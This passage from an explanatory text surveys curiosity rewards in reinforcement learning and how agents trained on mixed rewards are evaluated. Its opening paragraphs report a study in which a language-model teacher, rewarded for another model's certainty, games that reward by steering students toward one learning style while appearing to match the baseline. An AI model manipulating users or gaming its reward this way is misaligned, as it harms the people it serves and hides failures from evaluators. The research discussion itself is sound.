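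The last row of the table is a case of reward hacking. This reward measures only how certain Gemma 7B is, regardless of whether it is right, so a teacher can earn it by pushing every student towards the same learning style. When one student said they loved stories and games, the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too" and proposed experiments. The student soon agreed that they learned best by doing things. Against the baseline, this teacher won 96% of comparisons with students who preferred hands-on activities and 0.5% with those who preferred stories. Its average of about 48% makes it look roughly equal to the baseline.

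The teacher with the certainty reward also had the best results for overall quality, so a judge that didn't consider the student's preference missed the problem entirely. This teacher had in effect learned to influence the student instead of learning about them. The student moved towards the model's opinion, which is the reverse of sycophancy. Jaques, who led the work on rewarding agents for influence, also co-wrote this study.

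Comparing the estimate with the true style removes this incentive, but a company would not know real users' preferences. It could train on simulated users, as Wan and colleagues did, and hope that the model also learns to ask real users about their preferences. Each simulated student had one of only two possible preferences and often stated it when asked. The researchers also built a harder task, in which an assistant recommends exercise to users with 20 attributes, five of them relevant. A scripted agent succeeded 88% of the time, so the task is solvable, but the researchers report no results on it for a model trained with the curiosity reward.

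### Exploring before there is a task

Curiosity can also help an agent that uses software tools, because designers may not know in advance what tasks a new environment allows. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba in which a language model explores first and then sets itself tasks. This order resembles that of the robotics competition Baldassarre described, in which free play came before the organisers set any goals.

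The exploration works as follows:

1. The designers write a profile of the environment, listing the things in it, their properties and what the agent can do with them.
2. A language model reads the profile and tries out actions, starting with a broad survey and then following up promising discoveries. In the second stage it sees only its most recent observations, which helps to prevent it from settling into one pattern.
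3. A language model turns the record of this exploration into tasks that suit the users' preferences, and extracts a solution to each from the actions that worked.
4. An agent replays the solution to check that the task is possible.

Zhai and colleagues use a prompt and a high temperature, rather than a curiosity reward, to produce what they call curiosity-driven exploration. A higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common. For example, raising it from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities of two actions from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. The agent receives rewards only later, when it trains on the tasks.

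The agent gets no novelty bonus, so it can't learn to exploit one, but it also doesn't learn from its findings how to explore better, as an agent trained on a bonus can. Its discoveries depend heavily on the profile, and a feature missing from the profile may never appear in a task. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks users will judge the agent on are unknown during training, so the agent's own tasks are only a stand-in for them.

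Other systems do reward a model for inventing useful tasks. In R-Zero, as described by He and colleagues, one model earns the most for problems that another model answers with about 50% confidence. An ambiguous question could keep confidence at that level indefinitely without teaching anything, so this reward has the same weakness as a bonus for prediction error. CPMobius, a 2026 system, instead rewards the task-setting model for changes in the other model's performance. This is a form of learning progress, and an ambiguous question would stop earning rewards once the other model stopped improving.

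## How mixed-reward agents are evaluated

Zhai and colleagues' agent trains on tasks it sets itself, so it can get better at them without becoming more useful to anyone. Total reward is a poor test of a mixed-reward agent for a similar reason. It rises when any one component rises enough to outweigh any fall in the others, even if that component was only a means to something else.

Suppose a museum trains a robot guide. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each exhibit it shows, a novelty bonus for going somewhere new, and a reward for visitors' approval. The museum wants visitors to learn something, and tests this with a short quiz after the tour. The numbers below are invented.

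| Stage of training | Task reward | Novelty bonus | Approval | Total reward | Visitors' quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 60% |
| Middle | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 55% |
| Late | 8 | 8 | 9 | 25 | 40% |

By the end, the robot leads visitors down unfamiliar corridors and tells them jokes. Its total reward has risen by two thirds, while the quiz score has dropped by 20 points. The task reward provides some warning because it falls between the middle and late stages, but it did not fall when the quiz score first dropped. The museum would need a measure outside the training reward and a way to tell which reward component caused the trouble.

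Researchers use seven main designs to find out such things.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure task reward alone | A bonus that distracts the agent from the task | Flaws in the task reward |
| Remove one component at a time | A component that the full mixture depends on | Components that can stand in for each other |
| Sweep the weights | A result that depends on one lucky setting | Settings outside the sweep |
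| Profile behaviour on several axes | A gain on one axis that comes with a loss on another | Anything that no axis measures |
| Remove the social source | Dependence on a teacher or partner | Whether the agent can recognise a bad partner |
| Use unfamiliar or hostile partners | Habits that work only with training partners | Kinds of partner that nobody included |
| Watch episodes by hand | Exploits that nobody thought to measure | Rare failures |

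### Task reward across many games

Task reward works best as a test when the designers actually want a high score, as in most Atari research. Even then, the choice of games can decide the result. For years, researchers tuned their novelty bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and often reported results on only a few other games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) checked whether the gains carried over to the rest of the standard Atari collection.

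One study trained every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames. It compared RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action some of the time (1% of the time after an initial period). It also tested NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the agent's network instead of a bonus to its reward. After tuning each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers ran all the methods on 60 games, with five runs per game in the plotted results.

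In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count methods reached about 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. In the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore because rewards are rare, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar they did worse. Across the whole collection of games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. The methods that did best in Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse elsewhere. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy overall.

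The table shows average scores in five of the games after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 | 5,589 |
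| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 4,433 |

Researchers would conclude that every bonus works if they published only the first row, but would recommend pseudo-counts and reject ICM if they published only the Seaquest results.

Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. The first was that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the agents explore too much in easier games. When they retuned RND and one of the pseudo-count methods on five different games, scores rose in those five but not in other easy games. The second was that the agents needed longer training. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

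They suspect that Rainbow already provides some of the benefits of a bonus. It stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it can learn from a rare event without a reward for seeking it out. Results on Venture fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues' PPO agents did well there only with RND, while Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration scored over 1,400 without any bonus. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a bonus seems able to make up for a weakness that some learning algorithms have and others don't.

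The comparison isolates the bonuses, so it does not fully represent the methods they came from. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), states that its version of RND omitted other techniques from the original paper that had been critical to the final score. The results therefore show what the RND formula adds to Rainbow, but are weaker evidence about the complete RND agent.

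Later work has partly superseded the pessimistic conclusion. Chen and colleagues report that EIPO, which adjusts the bonus's weight during training, also outperformed noisy networks. The older result still holds for bonuses with fixed weights and is a good reason to test on games not used for tuning.

### Removing a component, or turning it down

In an ablation, researchers train the agent again without one component to find out what that component contributes. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) did this in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, using a simulated robot with wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. A software tutor gave the robot commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five objects made 180 possible commands, and the researchers trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120.

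The robot earned task reward for carrying out a command, plus a bonus for varied movements. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, the tutor named that goal, even if it was not the one requested. This feedback was something the robot heard, with no reward attached. The researchers then compared three levels of curiosity, with ten runs of each:

- no reward for curiosity
- a curiosity reward for what the robot saw and felt
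- a curiosity reward for all of that and the tutor's feedback

An ablation that tests agents at only one point in training can't distinguish those that learn slowly from those that will never learn. After 60,000 rounds of training, Tinker and colleagues' fully curious robots succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they hadn't been trained on, and the incurious ones on 41%. But the incurious robots were still improving, and after another 60,000 rounds they reached 80.8%, so curiosity mainly made the robots learn faster.

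The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. In an announcement from OIST, the researchers' institute, titled *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker says that the curious robots gained "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language" in half the time. The figures support the claim about speed, but "genuine understanding" is a generous description of success on three-part commands. That success also depended heavily on vocabulary size. With only 48 possible commands, the success rate on untrained ones was 29%.

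Testing three levels of curiosity is a small sweep of the reward weights. A finer sweep can show whether a good result depends on one exact setting. Chen and colleagues found that the best weight for RND varied widely between games. But the number of agents to train grows quickly with the size of the sweep. Five values for each of three weights make 125 combinations, so running each combination five times means training 625 agents. Researchers also need a fixed measure for comparing the results, since the total reward changes with the weights.

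### Several measures at once

A single score does not show how agents differ in behavior. In NetHack, agents trained with different rewards differed in how deep into the dungeon they went, how long they lived and how often they killed their pets. A profile is a set of such measures reported side by side.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used a profile to compare people with agents in Crafter, a simple game resembling Minecraft. They recruited 24 adults and analysed data from 26 children aged eight or over. Each person watched a short video about the controls and played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. The researchers recorded five measures:

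- the average share of the game's achievements reached in each episode
- the average share of the map visited in each episode
- the share of achievements reached at least once overall
- breadth, or how completely the player had worked through the easier achievements before the harder ones
- depth, or how far along a chain of achievements the player had got

The researchers trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, for a million steps. Two kinds trained on curiosity alone. NovelD agents sought the boundary between familiar and new situations, while APT agents sought varied situations. The third kind trained on task reward, earning 1 for each new achievement in an episode and a small reward for staying healthy.

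Adults beat the curiosity agents on all five measures. The task-reward agents beat the curiosity agents on most measures, but matched the adults only on the average share of achievements per episode, the measure closest to what those agents were rewarded for. If that had been the only measure, the task-reward agents would have seemed to explore as well as adults. OpenAI risked the same kind of overestimate by using thumbs ratings in both training and testing.

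The profile also showed that a curiosity reward may not increase the quantity it targets. Lidayan and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a player spreads its time evenly over many different situations. APT's reward was meant to increase entropy, but APT had lower entropy than the other trained agents. One possible reason is that APT's reward and the researchers' measure used different descriptions of situations, so an agent could have high entropy under one description and low entropy under the other.

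Someone still has to choose which axes a profile measures. Four of the five measures in Crafter depend on the game's list of achievements, so a player who spent 20 minutes building a stone maze would score poorly. A profile also doesn't show how to choose between an agent that is better on three axes and one that is better on two.

### Similarity to people

When there is no agreed task, researchers sometimes ask how closely an agent's play resembles a person's. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, turned this into a number. They shrank every screen to a grid of 8 × 8 cells with four levels of brightness, then compared the screens that an agent had seen with those in recordings of people:

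similarity = (different screens seen by both) / (different screens seen by either)

Researchers collected over two billion steps of play from up to seven agents in each of four games, Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft. The agents included RND and ICM, each trained with and without task reward; PPO trained on task reward; an agent that acted at random; and one that did nothing. For each of the 26 pairs of agent and game, the researchers calculated the agent's task reward, its similarity to people and three measures of curiosity. They calculated these from the recorded play, so they didn't have to train a new agent for each measure.

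| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (variety of screens seen) | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain (how much the agent could learn about the game) | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment (influence over what comes next) | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that curiosity may be a better guide than task reward for designers who want agents to play like people. However, one of the agents does nothing and scores at or near the bottom on every measure, which strengthens the correlations. In Seaquest, the correlation between input entropy and similarity to human play, calculated from the published values, is 0.89 for all seven agents but 0.62 without the idle one. Both figures are uncertain because there are so few agents per game.

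The similarity formula is biased against agents that explore further than people did. Suppose people's recordings contain 100,000 different screens. An agent that sees all of them and 900,000 others scores 0.1, while an agent that sees half of them and nothing else scores 0.5. In the Atari games, each agent played 100 million frames, while the human recordings contained about 250,000. The formula also ignores the order of events, so an agent could visit the same rooms as a skilled player but fail in all of them.

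The Crafter study is more informative about people than the other study, because the researchers controlled the instructions and knew who was playing. Its ranking of the measures was also different. People with higher entropy and empowerment reached more achievements, but information gain showed no such relationship. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they calculated information gain differently and compared it with different things. Together they suggest that no measure of curiosity can safely replace measuring what the agent achieved.

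Comparison with people can still expose an agent that gets a normal score in a very abnormal way, and suggest abilities that the agent lacks. Lidayan and colleagues' agents needed over 100 times as much play as people to do about as well. Some of that gap comes from experience, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before. Setting goals may explain another part. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who stated goals more often ("I need meat!") also reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is tiny, and the researchers call this finding preliminary.

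An agent can meet its designers' objective without resembling people. In Seaquest, PPO earned five times as much reward as random play but was only half as similar to people as random play was. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent made iron pickaxes more often than human players did, after training that gradually reduced the pressure to imitate them.

Resemblance to people is also an incomplete measure, because people get bored, make mistakes and play for their own reasons, and a perfect copy would do the same. The robot guide could move and talk exactly like a human guide whose visitors learn nothing. The comparison also depends on which people set the standard. In Crafter, adults beat children on every measure but breadth, and some skilled players pursued one line of progress while others tried many things.

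### Changing the company an agent keeps

An agent that learns from or with others may depend on them for its score. One test is to remove them, as when the caregiver left the grid or the expert left GoalCycle3D. Tinker and colleagues did not run this test. Their tutor named the robot's achievements at every level of curiosity, so the results don't show how much the robot would have learned from a silent tutor.

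Researchers can also keep the social partner but make it less responsive. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) describes a virtual infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver. The infant received only a curiosity reward, and the researchers varied how closely the caregiver's behaviour depended on what the infant did. With a highly responsive caregiver, the infant learned to make better predictions about difficult situations involving the caregiver and the balls.

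*Intrinsically Motivated Social Play in Virtual Infants* compares four kinds of curiosity in the same environment, based on surprise, uncertainty, novelty and learning progress. Novelty and uncertainty produced the most varied experience and the most interaction. That result is partly expected, because a novelty reward encourages something close to variety. The prediction test is more independent, because the infant was not rewarded for doing well on it. Neither test shows whether the infant would do anything a real caregiver wanted, since nobody gave it a task.

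Testing an agent with a responsive caregiver only shows how it behaves with a helpful partner. To find out how it copes with other kinds, researchers have to test it with partners it did not train with. Most of the scores in Cleanup, Harvest and Hanabi came from groups that had trained together, and such groups can develop habits that outside partners don't understand.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) test how well agents play a familiar game with unfamiliar agents. The agents first learn the game together. Researchers then place some of them with unfamiliar agents and measure how well they do without further training. Because the agents already know the game, a drop in their score suggests that they have trouble with the unfamiliar agents. Leibo and colleagues trained the unfamiliar agents by reinforcement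 learning too, so they did not have to design every situation by hand. They made more than 80 test scenarios, covering social dilemmas, reciprocity and the sharing of resources and tasks, and found weaknesses that did not show in training scores.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) succeeded the original and keeps its principle of always testing agents in new social situations. Researchers who use its games don't always do so. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, reports results on four Melting Pot games but leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar partners and gives all the agents one shared reward. Those results measure cooperation within a group that trained together, so readers have to check which part of Melting Pot a paper used.

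An agent can score well in tests with unfamiliar partners by taking advantage of them, so researchers should also record how the partners fare. The tests also cover only the kinds of partner that someone thought to create. For example, MEDAL-ADR coped with noisy experts but then followed the anti-expert, a kind of partner that its first set of tests did not include.

### Which designs can find interactions?

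Two rewards interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Researchers measure this directly by training four agents: one with neither reward, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Matusch and colleagues' results for Montezuma's Revenge come close to this comparison. The figures are the average game score per step over all of training.

| | Without RND | With RND |
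|---|---|---|
| Without task reward | 0.0003 (random actions) | 0.2163 |
| With task reward | 0.0003 | 4.2374 |

Adding task reward multiplied the score by about 20 when the agent also had RND, but made no difference without it. If the two effects had simply added up, the agent with both rewards would have scored about 0.22. Each cell holds a single value, and the random agent did not learn at all, so this comparison is more an illustration than a careful test. The interaction helped here because RND brought the agent to places with points to collect, and the task reward taught it to collect them.

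Cheaper designs can miss a harmful interaction. The next table gives invented failure rates for two situations.

| Rewards used in training | Failure needs both rewards | Either reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 0% | 40% |
| B only | 0% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

An agent may fail only when two rewards are combined, or either reward alone may be enough to cause the failures. Designers who add each reward separately to a working agent will see no failures in the first case and approve both rewards. OpenAI tested many of its changes to GPT-4o separately in this way before combining them. Designers who start with the full mixture and remove one reward at a time will catch the first case, because removing either reward stops the failures. In the second case, removing either reward changes nothing, so they may wrongly conclude that neither causes the failures.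 Testing four agents, one with neither reward, one with each reward alone, and one with both, distinguishes the two cases.

A sweep of reward weights can detect an interaction between two rewards only if it varies both weights together. A test with unfamiliar partners can show whether a social reward makes agents more vulnerable to harmful partners, provided that researchers also test agents trained without that reward with the same partners.

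An evaluation can mislead researchers if it measures the wrong outcome. In the Oracle task, Klissarov and colleagues' agent with both rewards succeeded far more often than the agents with one. This looked like a helpful interaction between the rewards until they watched the agent play and saw that it was using an exploit. Watching can reveal an exploit, but researchers also need to compare the agent with the others to tell whether combining the rewards caused it. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent fails in 1% of its episodes, watching 50 episodes gives about a 39% chance of seeing a failure, and a 95% chance requires watching about 300.

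Measuring an interaction between rewards precisely takes many runs. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate carries the random variation of four averages instead of two. If 10 runs of each agent are enough to compare two agents, measuring an interaction with the same precision takes about 20 runs of each of four agents, or 80 runs in total instead of 20. The number of reward combinations also doubles with each added reward, from four with two rewards to 32 with five.

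With five rewards, designers could start with 12 of those 32 combinations: none of the rewards, each one alone, all but one, and all five. These would show which rewards cause the failure in both situations in the table above. But they would not be enough if the agent failed whenever A and B were together and also whenever C and D were together. No agent trained on a single reward would fail, and every agent trained on four would, because removing one reward leaves at least one of the two pairs in place. The designers would know that some combination caused the failures, but would have to train more agents to find out which.
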